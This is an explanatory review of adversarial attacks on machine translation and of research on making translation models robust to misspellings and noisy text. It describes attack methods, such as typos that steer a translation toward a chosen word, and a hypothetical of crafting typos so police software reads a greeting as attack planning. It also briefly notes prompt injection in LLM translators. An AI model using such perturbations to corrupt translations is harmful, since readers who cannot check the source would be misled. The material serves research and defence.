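# Adversarial attacks on machine translation: what they reveal and whether they improve the models

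## What is an adversarial attack on a translation system?

Machine translation is translation by software. An adversarial attack on a translation system is a small, deliberate change to the source text that should barely affect the translation but makes it much worse. The idea came from image recognition. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how adding an unnoticeable pattern to a photograph of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon. Readers can see even a single swapped letter in a text, so the test for text is whether a competent reader would still understand the sentence correctly.

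### How a translation model works

Today's translation systems are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the network on examples.

Before the network receives a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) ran about half a million English words through the tokenizer of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and only about 10,000 came out as a single token. This matters for attacks because one wrong letter can turn a word that appeared thousands of times in the training data into a string of fragments that hardly ever appeared together.

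In the classic design, a part of the network called the encoder turns the source tokens into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. A second part, the decoder, then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far. If x is the source text and y is a translation made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

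$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the source is "Guten Morgen". The decoder might assign a probability of 0.9 to "good", 0.8 to "morning" given "good", and 0.95 to the end-of-sentence marker after that. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Because each step depends on the earlier ones, a bad token near the start can spoil what follows.

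Developers train the model by raising the probability of the human translations in the training data. The usual measure of error is the log-loss, −log p(y|x), which grows as the correct translation becomes less probable. Many attacks work by searching for an edit to x that increases the log-loss.

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained to continue text of any kind, can also translate when given an instruction. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes one family of these models. The recommended prompt tells the model that it is a professional translator between two named languages, asks for the translation with no commentary, and then gives the source text. The model generates the translation token by token, and the formula above still holds, except that each step also depends on the instruction. Because the instruction and the source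 text arrive in a single stream, there is a security risk that researchers call prompt injection, in which the model may obey a sentence in the source text that looks like an order.

### Kinds of attack

A perturbation is a change to the source text. The changed text is an adversarial example if the model fails on it and a competent reader would not. The second condition excludes many changes. For example, changing one letter turns the German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), and a system that then writes "naked" has translated the word correctly. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, avoided such cases by allowing an edit only if the result was not already a word in the vocabulary.

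Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attack uses neither, and relies instead on general rules, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, or on the translations that the system returns. Companies mostly keep their parameters secret, so an outsider would usually be limited to black-box attacks. Lowd told The Register, for its article *Potato, potato. Toma6to, I'm going to kill you*, that the public can still experiment with a service like Google Translate as much as it likes.

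Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack only has to make the translation worse, and the attacker doesn't choose the error in advance. He, Meister and Su (2019) give an example of this kind of damage in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, but when they changed "smart" to "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". This is not strictly an adversarial example, because the edit changes the meaning and so the correct translation changes too. The translation is still wrong, because "tall" should describe the people and not the speaker.

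A targeted attack has to put a chosen word or meaning into the translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues took a German sentence introducing a man as a violin maker and psychotherapist, and changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut". This changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in their model's English translation. They also describe an intermediate type, the controlled attack, which only has to remove a word from the translation. In a sentence about a woman named Auguste, changing her name to "Afuiguste" replaced "Augustine" with "Rutgers" in the English.

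These examples come from a weak model that the researchers had trained on transcripts of TED talks. It translated the *unaltered* sentence about the psychotherapist as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist", and in the other sentence it had changed 1901 to 1931 and Frankfurt to France even before the attack. The examples therefore show that an attacker can steer a translation towards a chosen word, but they are poor evidence of how hard this would be against a good system.

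### How researchers score a translation

To say that an attack made a translation worse, researchers need a number, and three scores turn up in most of this literature.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. The score is easy to compute but does not measure meaning. A paper by He and colleagues describes a visitor who used Google Translate to read the ticket rules of Zurich Zoo. Under the German rules, children could enter free on their birthday. The English translation left out "on their birthday", and staff refused to let the visitor's son in free. With the correct English as the reference, that mistranslation scores about 83 under the standard BLEU formula. By comparison, the French-to-English model of Ebrahimi and colleagues averaged 37.5 on its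 whole test set of clean text.

The second score, chrF, makes a similar comparison using sequences of characters. It gives partial credit for the right word in the wrong grammatical form, so it is less harsh on translations into languages with many word endings.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source, the output and a reference, and predicts how good a person would judge the output to be. Related metrics such as CometKiwi don't use a reference. Papers report COMET on a scale of 0 to 1 or multiply it by 100, and on either scale the scores have to be interpreted quite differently from BLEU scores. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports both kinds of score for several sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models, translating from Chinese into Arabic. The largest Gemma 3 model got 26.03 on spBLEU, a version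 of BLEU computed on subword tokens, and 83.97 on COMET. The smallest got 0.18 and 47.11. So output that shares almost nothing with the reference can still get a COMET score of 47, and a drop of a few COMET points can mean a serious loss of quality.

None of these scores is enough to determine whether a translation is right. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) notes that BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, have repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgments. The organisers of WMT25, the 2025 round of the field's main competition, let human ratings override their automatic ranking.

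### The "good morning" arrest

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette, and captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Militants had used bulldozers in earlier attacks, which made the photograph look worse. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, reported in The Times of Israel that a police spokeswoman confirmed the man was arrested on suspicion of incitement and released soon afterwards.

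Much of the detail comes from the newspaper Haaretz, including the claim that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. According to *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017), police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's fuller account. A Facebook engineering manager, however, admitted the translation error and apologised in a statement to Gizmodo for *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*.

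The cause of the error is less clear. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that the system mistook the Arabic word for another that differs by one character, and Magid also reports a one-letter difference. Arab News, however, saw no apparent similarity between the phrases. Readers commenting on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, worked out that the caption used a colloquial verb form, short for "may God give them a good morning", and proposed several explanations. Replacing one letter would give "slaughter them", and dropping one would give a verb that can mean "hurt". Another reader found an obscure dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning", which would explain the error without any misreading. Facebook's statement doesn't favor any of these explanations, so the one-letter story is plausible but unproven.

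The mistranslation was an accident. The man wrote ordinary Arabic and nobody had tampered with it, so the post was not an adversarial example. Researchers cite it to show what a bad translation can do when the reader cannot check the original, and to argue for better testing. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) cites press reports of it. Lowd asked what someone could do on purpose. An attacker could send a stranger "Good morning, any plans today?" with a few typos, chosen so that police software translates it as a question about plans for an attack. The stranger sees a greeting and answers "Yes, of course!" Lowd offered this only as a possibility.

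Similar accidents happen with other phrases. For *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), a bilingual annotator searched the translations of 2,200 Arabic tweets for fluent English that dangerously changed the original meaning. The software consistently translated the Gulf dialect's verb for "want" as "father", so "I want to die now" became "My father is now dead". Because the English is fluent, a reader who doesn't know Arabic has no reason to doubt it.

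### What attacks are for

Researchers use attacks to train models and to find errors that ordinary tests miss. Starting from just 200 English sentences, He and colleagues found 64 faulty cases in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator.

This use matters more now that the standard tests have become too easy. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their report on the final WMT25 results, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy ...". Kalikman and colleagues used an attack to rewrite English test sentences, which lowered the average score on xCOMET, another metric related to COMET, from 0.93 to 0.82 across three translation models and five target languages. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained an LLM to do the rewriting and lowered average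 COMET on the WMT25 sentences from 0.63 to 0.48.

These rewrites stretch the definition, though. In one of Kalikman and colleagues' examples, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report becomes one about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market. This is a new sentence, and it may be harder to translate, for people as well. Using it makes the test more demanding, but a lower score on it doesn't show that a small change broke the model.

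Adversarial training requires the stricter definition because developers pair the perturbed source with the translation of the original and add the pair to the training data. If the edit changed the meaning, the model learns a wrong translation, such as "night" for "naked".

Both uses rest on the idea that the worst case carries information which an average leaves out. Xu and colleagues give the formal version. The ordinary risk of a model is its expected loss over natural inputs:

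$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y)\big]$$

The adversarial risk replaces the loss on each input with the largest loss on any input x′ within some small distance ε of it:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)\Big]$$

For text, the distance can be a limit on edits, such as one replaced letter.

A sentence of ten six-letter words, written in an alphabet of 30 characters, has 60 × 29 = 1,740 variants with a single letter replaced. If a model translates 1,739 of them adequately but turns the last into a threat, the average quality over all the variants hardly changes, and a tester who tries ten at random will miss the bad one more than 99% of the time. An attacker needs to find only that one, but replacing two letters gives about 1.5 million variants, too many to try in turn. White-box attackers therefore use gradients to estimate which replacements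 will do the most damage.

Xu and colleagues note that the worst input near a natural one need not look like anything that occurs naturally. Probably no one has ever made the typo "Psy6hothearpeiut", so a model's failure on it is little evidence of how often ordinary users get a bad translation. Measuring that requires testing the model on mistakes that people actually make.

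## Do misspellings break translation, and does training on them help?

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three translation models on misspellings that people actually make, called natural noise, and on errors that a program generates by a simple rule, called synthetic noise. The models are long out of date, so the results don't show how today's models cope. But the study started a disagreement about whether training on artificial typos prepares a model for real ones.

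### The 2017 experiment

Of the three models, Nematus processed text as subword tokens, char2char read and wrote single characters, and charCNN treated each word as a unit but computed its representation from its letters. Reading letters ought to help with misspellings, because "nosie" has all the letters of "noise", whereas a subword model may split the two into unrelated fragments. Belinkov and Bisk used existing versions of Nematus and char2char, and trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks. They then had all three models translate other TED talks from German and Czech into English, and charCNN also translated from French.

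They made synthetic noise with four rules. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word ("noise" becomes "nosie"). Middle scrambling shuffles everything except the first and last letters ("nisoe"), and full scrambling shuffles the whole word ("iones"). A keyboard typo replaces one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard ("noide"). They applied one rule at a time to every word, but used swaps and middle scrambling only on words of at least four letters.

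Belinkov and Bisk created natural noise by compiling a table of words and their known misspellings from records of real mistakes, then replacing every word in the talks that had an entry. The French mistakes came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and learners' writing, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. The replacements changed about 40% of the words in the French and German test sets and 51% in the Czech one.

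Misspellings sharply lowered translation scores. Translating from German, Nematus scored 34.22 BLEU on clean text, 10.68 with natural errors, 3.39 with swaps and 0.61 with keyboard typos. Reading words letter by letter helped only a little, as charCNN fell from 34.79 to 14.02 with natural errors and to 9.25 with swaps. People do far better. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German speaker a scrambled version of a popular internet text about scrambled words. The speaker had never seen the text but translated it correctly, while char2char's output began "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated itself.

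Natural noise left more than half of the German words unchanged, so the higher scores on natural errors don't show that a real misspelling does less damage than a swap. Hardly anyone writes a text with a typo in every word, but Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered words and found substantial losses even when it was low.

An obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before translating. One test of this used Google Translate and Google's own spell-checker, accepting the first suggestion for every error. In French, the score fell from 43.3 on clean text to 16.7 with natural errors, and the spell-checker raised it only to 21.4. In German, it fell from 38.7 to 18.6 and rose to 25.0 after correction. In Czech, the spell-checker slightly lowered the score on misspelled text, from 12.3 to 11.2, because it often offered a long list of possible word forms. Accepting the first suggestion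 is crude, so a better corrector might recover more. But many of the French errors were wrong homophones, which a tool that only looks for non-words will miss because they are real words.

### Averaging letters and training on noise

Belinkov and Bisk then tried two ways to make the models sturdier. The first was to represent a word by the plain average of its letters. A network stores each character as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If a word has the letters c₁ to c_n with embeddings e(c₁) to e(c_n), its representation is

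$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

This model averages the embeddings of a word's letters, so scrambling their order has no effect. In French it scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, whereas charCNN fell to 1.71 on fully scrambled text. However, it scored about 8 points lower than charCNN on clean text. One likely reason is that it cannot tell anagrams apart, such as "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel). It also scored only 4.27 on text with keyboard typos, which introduce a new letter and so change the average. In Czech it scored 3.73 even on clean text, perhaps because Czech word forms are so complex.

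The second remedy was to train on noise. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the source side of the training data with a misspelled copy and kept the correct translations. This is a mild form of adversarial training, since it doesn't search for the edits that would hurt the model most. Stronger forms use the model's gradients to find those edits. The table gives charCNN's BLEU scores for French-to-English translation, with a row for each kind of training text and a column for each kind of test text.

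| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Full scrambling | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scrambling | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambling + typos | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
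| Scrambling + typos + natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of noise mostly protects the model against that kind alone. Training on fully scrambled words also helps with swaps, but only because a swap is one way to scramble a word. Training on swaps made the model worse at handling keyboard typos than training on clean text did. Training on a mixture of all three kinds protects the model broadly, but lowers its score on clean text by 5 to 6 points.

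The last column matters most for ordinary users. Training on synthetic noise hardly helped with real errors. The model trained on scrambling and typos scored 18.71, against 17.42 for the model trained on clean text. Only training on natural errors worked, and even that model's score of 36.00 probably overstates how well it would cope with misspellings it had never seen. The training and test errors came from the same table, which had fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the model had already seen many of the test errors.

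Belinkov and Bisk went through about 40 of the German errors by hand to find out why synthetic noise failed. They found that 34% came from spelling a word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another 32% from leaving out a letter, such as "Babysiter". Their four rules for generating synthetic noise can't leave out a letter, because none of them changes the length of a word.

### What the filters learned

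It is a little surprising that charCNN could learn to read scrambled words at all, because it is built to detect letters in a particular order. It does this with 1,000 filters, each of which slides along the word and looks at six letters at a time. At position i, a filter computes

$$h_i = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j \cdot e_{i+j} + b\Big)$$

Here e_{i+j} is the embedding of the letter in the j-th place of the window, w_j is the filter's list of weights for that place, and b is a constant. The model keeps each filter's largest value across the word. If the six lists of weights differ, the filter responds to a pattern such as "sch" at the start of the window. If they are all equal, the order of the six letters doesn't affect the sum, and the filter works much like the averaging model.

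Belinkov and Bisk therefore measured how much the weights varied across the six places, averaged over all the filters. The variance was by far the lowest in the model trained on fully scrambled words, much higher after training on keyboard typos or natural errors, and in between after training on the mixture. So training on scrambled words pushes the filters towards plain averaging, which makes sense because there is no letter order left to learn from. The charCNN trained on scrambled words still beat the averaging model on scrambled French, scoring 39.73 against 34.26.

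Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different filters in the mixed model specialise in different kinds of noise. Their measurement can't confirm this, because an average over 1,000 filters would also fall in the middle if every filter had learned the same compromise.

### Why a later study disagreed

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reported the opposite result. They used the same collection of TED talks and the same kind of natural errors, but kept those errors out of the training data. Instead, they trained on synthetic errors. They left each word unchanged with 60% probability, and otherwise deleted, inserted or substituted a random character or swapped two neighbouring ones, each with 10% probability. They generated new errors on every pass through the data, so the model saw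 different misspellings of the same sentence.

On German text with as many natural errors as possible, with 39% of the words misspelled, this training raised the score from 12.49 to 23.34. It lowered the score on clean German from 34.20 to 33.53. On text with as many errors as possible, the French score rose from 11.48 to 19.43 and the Czech score from 16.64 to 18.91, and both changed by less than a point on clean text. The training therefore recovered half of the points lost to misspellings in German, but only about a fifth in Czech.

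They then tested the kinds of noise one at a time. The table shows scores on the German text with the maximum number of natural errors. The model trained without noise scored 12.49, and the model trained on all four kinds scored 23.34.

| Kind of training noise | Used alone | Left out of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
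| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion matters most, followed by insertion. Without deletion, the gain from training shrinks from almost 11 points to about 2.5. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise included neither, which largely explains why it didn't help them. The importance of deletion also fits their count of German errors, about a third of which were missing letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that adding and removing letters changes the distances between the other letters, so the filters have to rely less on a letter's exact position.

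The two studies differ in other ways, and no experiment has separated the effects of all these differences. Belinkov and Bisk put an error into nearly every word of their synthetic training data, made only one fixed copy of it, and used an older type of network. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the words clean, which is a plausible reason why their training reduced translation quality on clean text so little. They left 90% clean when they tried a single kind of noise, but they reported those models' scores only on text with as many natural errors as possible.

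Some later evidence suggests that the amount of noise in the training data matters. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) describes models for translating ancient manuscripts, which have gaps, scribal errors and letters misread by scanning software. To imitate this damage, the researchers deleted 2% of the characters, swapped another 2% with a neighbour and replaced 10% with letters of similar shape. Models trained on a lot of this noise did best on very noisy text, while models trained on little noise did best on nearly clean text. A developer therefore has to guess how damaged the real input will be. The test damage was also simulated, so the scores don't directly show how well the models would translate real damaged manuscripts.

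### Reddit posts

Text on the internet departs from standard text in more ways than misspelling. Michel and Neubig (2018) built a dataset to test this, *MTNT* (Machine Translation of Noisy Text). They collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese, and threw out those that contained links, came from bots or were in the wrong language. To find noisy comments, they selected those that a statistical model of clean text rated as very improbable. English and French comments also had to contain at least one word that did not occur in a large body of clean text. Professional translators then translated the comments between English and each of the other two languages, producing about 1,000 test sentences in each direction, plus between 5,775 and 36,058 training examples.

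A standard model that scored 33.52 BLEU on news from English into French scored 21.77 on the Reddit comments. It is unclear how much of that drop is due to noise, since Reddit users also write about different topics than journalists do. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, a 2024 paper that also tested models on MTNT, notes that no cleaned versions of the comments exist, so nobody can isolate the effect of noise by comparing a model's scores on noisy and clean versions of the same text.

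Karpukhin and colleagues' noise training made little difference on MTNT. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in the other direction. They call this finding preliminary because they did not try many noise recipes, but they have a good explanation, which is that misspellings are a small part of what makes these comments hard to translate. The other difficulties are slang, new words and names, borrowings from other languages, loose grammar and emojis. Even the unusual spellings are often nothing like typos. "Catho", for instance, is a common French short form of "catholique", and a model that has learned to tolerate one missing letter won't recognise a word that has lost five.

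Michel and Neubig counted 2.18 misspellings per 100 words in the English Reddit comments, about ten times the rate in a standard news test but still low. In Karpukhin and colleagues' German experiment, natural errors in 2.44% of the words lowered the score of a model trained without noise by only about 1.5 BLEU, and training on noise recovered just 0.22 of that. So the null result on Reddit is expected even if the training works exactly as claimed.

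Training on real comments did help. After Michel and Neubig gave their model one extra pass through the Reddit training data, its English-to-French score rose from 21.77 to 29.73. But the translations were often still wrong. One French comment, which had no misspellings, used the idiom "faire la gueule" to say that the writer missed sulking in the metro. The original model translated this as "I do not know what is going on in the metro", and the retrained one as "I do not want to be in the metro".

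### Models that read text differently

Another approach is to change how the model represents text, so that a misspelling alters the input less. Using characters instead of subword tokens is not enough, as the failures of charCNN and char2char show. *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level* (Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah, 2021) confirmed this on real French posts from Facebook, Twitter and a health forum. A subword model scored 27.5 BLEU and char2char scored 23.8, with both trained on subtitles. Much of the problem came from characters that char2char had not seen in training, such as emojis. It also had trouble copying names, and turned the username "Cllaude468" into "Claudea64666". Shrinking its character vocabulary helped a lot, presumably because the training data then contained more unknown characters and the model learned to handle them.

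A model that reads bytes can represent any character, because computers store all text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values. According to *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling* (2025), earlier work found that the byte-based model ByT5 handled noise better than mT5, its subword counterpart. The same paper notes that translation at this level works especially well when there are few example translations to learn from. It adds that fully character-level translation never caught on, partly because the much longer input makes it inefficient.

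*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports converting a language model with 27 billion parameters from subword tokens to bytes. The converted model was better at operations on single characters, but its output was still two to four times as long. On Chinese tasks such as counting and reversing characters, its scores rose from 6–23% to 25–37%, so it still got most answers wrong. These tasks tested spelling, not translation, but they suggest that a model can make mistakes with characters even when its input spells out every one.

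Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) took a more radical approach in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*. They turned each source sentence into an image, cut the image into overlapping slices and fed the slices to an otherwise standard translation model. A typo leaves most of the slices nearly unchanged. On German text with permuted letters, their visual model scored 25.9 BLEU and the subword model scored 1.9. On clean TED talks in seven languages, the visual model was 1.5 points ahead in German and 0.4 to 1.3 points behind in the others.

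Look-alike characters, such as a Latin "a" in a Russian word, barely affected the visual model because they look the same in an image, even though their codes differ. The subword model's score fell towards zero as more of these characters appeared. Replacing letters with numbers also caused it to make errors. The researchers changed "ans" (years) to "an5" and "une" (a) to "un3" in a French sentence about a 70-year-old man who wanted a new hip. The subword model produced "A 75-year-old man wants a third new hip", while the visual model translated both the age and the hip correctly.

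On the French comments in MTNT, however, the visual model scored 26.3 and the subword model 26.4. As with noise training, making a model tolerant of odd spelling does little for text whose main difficulty is slang. The visual model gained about a point on the Japanese comments, but both models translated them very poorly. It also took about twice as long to train as the subword model at the setting that usually worked best.

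More recent work has made this kind of model faster. Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, gave existing language models a small image-reading network that compresses each source word into a single list of numbers. For scripts that the original tokenizer splits into many pieces, this shortened the input and made producing output up to four times faster. Quality also improved. Translating from Thai into English, the smallest of their three models scored 36.5 on a variant of chrF with ordinary tokens, 46.9 with a similar network that read bytes, and 48.6 with images. These scores are for clean text, so they show that reading images need not hurt translation, but not how well the system handles typos.

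The latest evidence on typos comes from tasks other than translation. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. When they replaced 10% of the characters in English passages, perplexity rose from 269 to 18,581 for a standard model and from 139 to 185 for a model that takes images of words as input. Both were small models trained for five hours, so the standard one is a weak baseline.

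*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared PIXEL, a model that reads text as images, with BERT, a subword model, on classifying sentences. When a program imitating common typing mistakes added typos at a rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, and PIXEL lost 3.5%. The typos made BERT's input about 30% longer by breaking words into fragments, but hardly changed the length of PIXEL's input. However, PIXEL was harder to train, and some training runs failed at settings where BERT always succeeded. It was also weaker on clean English, scoring 65.7% against BERT's 76.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so its advantage appears only when the text contains a lot of typos.

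## When does a changed translation count as a failure?

All the misspelling experiments score the translation of a misspelled sentence against the correct translation of the original. This is fair only if the misspelled sentence still means the same thing. Most readers can recognise "noise" in "nosie", but perhaps not in "iones", and a model that can't translate an unreadable word hasn't made a mistake. Attacks that replace whole words make the problem worse, because a new word often changes the correct translation.

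In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Michel, Li and colleagues objected that earlier work, including papers by Belinkov and Bisk and by Ebrahimi and colleagues, had mostly measured the damage to the translation and ignored what the edit did to the source. By their criterion, an attack should preserve the source text's meaning and destroy the translation's.

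### Measuring both sides

Let x be the original sentence and x̂ the perturbed one. The model translates them as y_M and ŷ_M, and y is the human reference translation. Michel and colleagues use two similarity scores, each between 0 and 1. The source similarity s_src(x, x̂) measures how much of the original meaning the perturbed sentence keeps. The target similarity s_tgt measures how close a translation is to the reference. The damage is the share of its original score that the translation loses:

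$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

Taking a share makes languages comparable. Translations from French start with higher scores than translations from Czech, so they have more points to lose. If the attack happens to improve the translation, the damage is zero. The success of the attack is the sum

$$S = s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}}$$

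and the attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, which means that the translation lost more than the source did.

Here are two examples with made-up numbers. The first edit leaves the source similarity at 0.90, and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.24. The damage is 0.36/0.60 = 0.60, so S is 1.50 and the attack succeeds. The second edit lowers the source similarity to 0.50, and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The damage is 0.30, so S is 0.80. This attack fails because the edit changed the source more than it damaged the translation.

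Because S is a sum, heavy damage can make up for a badly altered source. An attack with a source similarity of 0.3 and damage of 0.8 would count as a success, although little of the original sentence is left. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary.

### Which score tracks meaning?

The formulas don't specify how to measure similarity, so Michel and colleagues compared three automatic scores with human judgments. The scores were BLEU, chrF, and METEOR, which matches words but also credits synonyms and different forms of the same word.

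They attacked a French-to-English model and had raters score 900 pairs of French sentences, each pairing an original with a version in which one, two or three words had been altered. The raters also scored 1,200 pairs of an English reference and a translation, 300 of which came from unperturbed sentences. Scores ran from 0, for completely different meanings or a meaningless sentence, to 5, for the same meaning in two well-formed sentences. A score of 2 meant that some key information differed. Two people rated every pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

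On the French pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.586 for chrF, 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. On the English pairs it was 0.497, 0.478 and 0.357, and the difference between chrF and METEOR was not statistically significant. One reason for the larger gap in French is that many of the French sentences contained words with swapped letters, for which chrF gives partial credit and BLEU gives none.

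chrF was the best of the three, but its correlation of 0.586 means that it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. It also can't detect when a small edit changes the meaning. "Nacht" (night) and "nackt" (naked) differ by one letter, so chrF would score two long sentences that differ only in that word as almost identical.

One of the paper's examples shows how the score can be misleading. An attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader would understand. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The month is gone, so the attack worked by the criterion as stated in words. However, chrF recorded no damage, because the reference was "This is from July, 1969" and the bad translation matched its "This is". The chrF similarity between the original and altered source was also only 0.54, because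 two misspelled words are a large part of a short sentence. Michel and colleagues list this attack as unsuccessful.

### How the criterion changes the ranking of attacks

Michel and colleagues then compared three versions of the same white-box attack, each of which altered up to three words per sentence. The unrestricted version could use any word in the vocabulary. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", replacing "why" with "building". The second could only replace a word with one of the ten words closest to it in the model's representations, a limit meant to keep the meaning close. It still replaced "why" with "interrogate". The third could only swap letters inside a word, and changed "Pourquoi" to "Puorquoi".

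The table gives the averages for a French-to-English Transformer, the standard network design for translation, that uses subword tokens. The scores are chrF, from 0 to 100, so an attack succeeds on average if the sum is above 100.

| Version | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| Similar word | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| Swapped letters | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

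The unrestricted attack does the most damage, but swapping letters does best when changes to the source also count. It was the only attack whose average score was above 100 for every model and language tested.

However, chrF favours letter swaps. When Michel and colleagues used METEOR instead, the similar-word attack preserved Czech and German sources better than letter swaps did, but not French ones. chrF was also least reliable on letter swaps, where its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.383. So there is good evidence that unrestricted word replacement often changes the meaning, but the ranking of the other two attacks is less certain.

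### Targeted attacks that only looked successful

The same problem affects targeted attacks, where success seems easier to check because the attacker wants a particular word to appear or disappear. An attacker who wants the Chinese word for "sleep" in the translation can write "sleeping" in the English source, and one who wants to remove the word for "work" can delete "working". In both cases the system correctly translates the text it receives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, found that earlier studies had counted such cases as successes.

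They measured the effect by attacking their own English-to-Chinese model on 1,418 news sentences. Using a bilingual dictionary, they classed a success as invalid if the edit itself had added or removed a source word with the targeted meaning. The table covers Seq2Sick, an attack meant to insert a word, and three attacks meant to remove one. The last column gives the success rates under a stricter setting that Wu and colleagues propose, in which every attack has to remove a word.

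| Attack | Old success rate | Invalid share | Success rate in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| Random replacement | 53.9% | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Variant of TextFooler | 84.6% | 60.8% | 32.8% |
| Targeted Flips | 45.6% | 67.7% | 34.5% |

Random replacement changed 30% of the tokens without looking for weaknesses in the model. Its old success rate of 54% was higher than that of Targeted Flips, which does look for them.

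In the new setting, the attacker picks a source word that the model translates correctly, such as "working", and may change any word except that one. The attack succeeds only if none of the dictionary's translations of the word appear in the output. This rule is needed because changing the rest of the sentence can change which translation is right. "Working" might mean doing a job in the original sentence and functioning in the altered one, and a system that switches to the Chinese word for the second meaning has made no error. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, since nobody can say how to translate a word correctly in a meaningless sentence.

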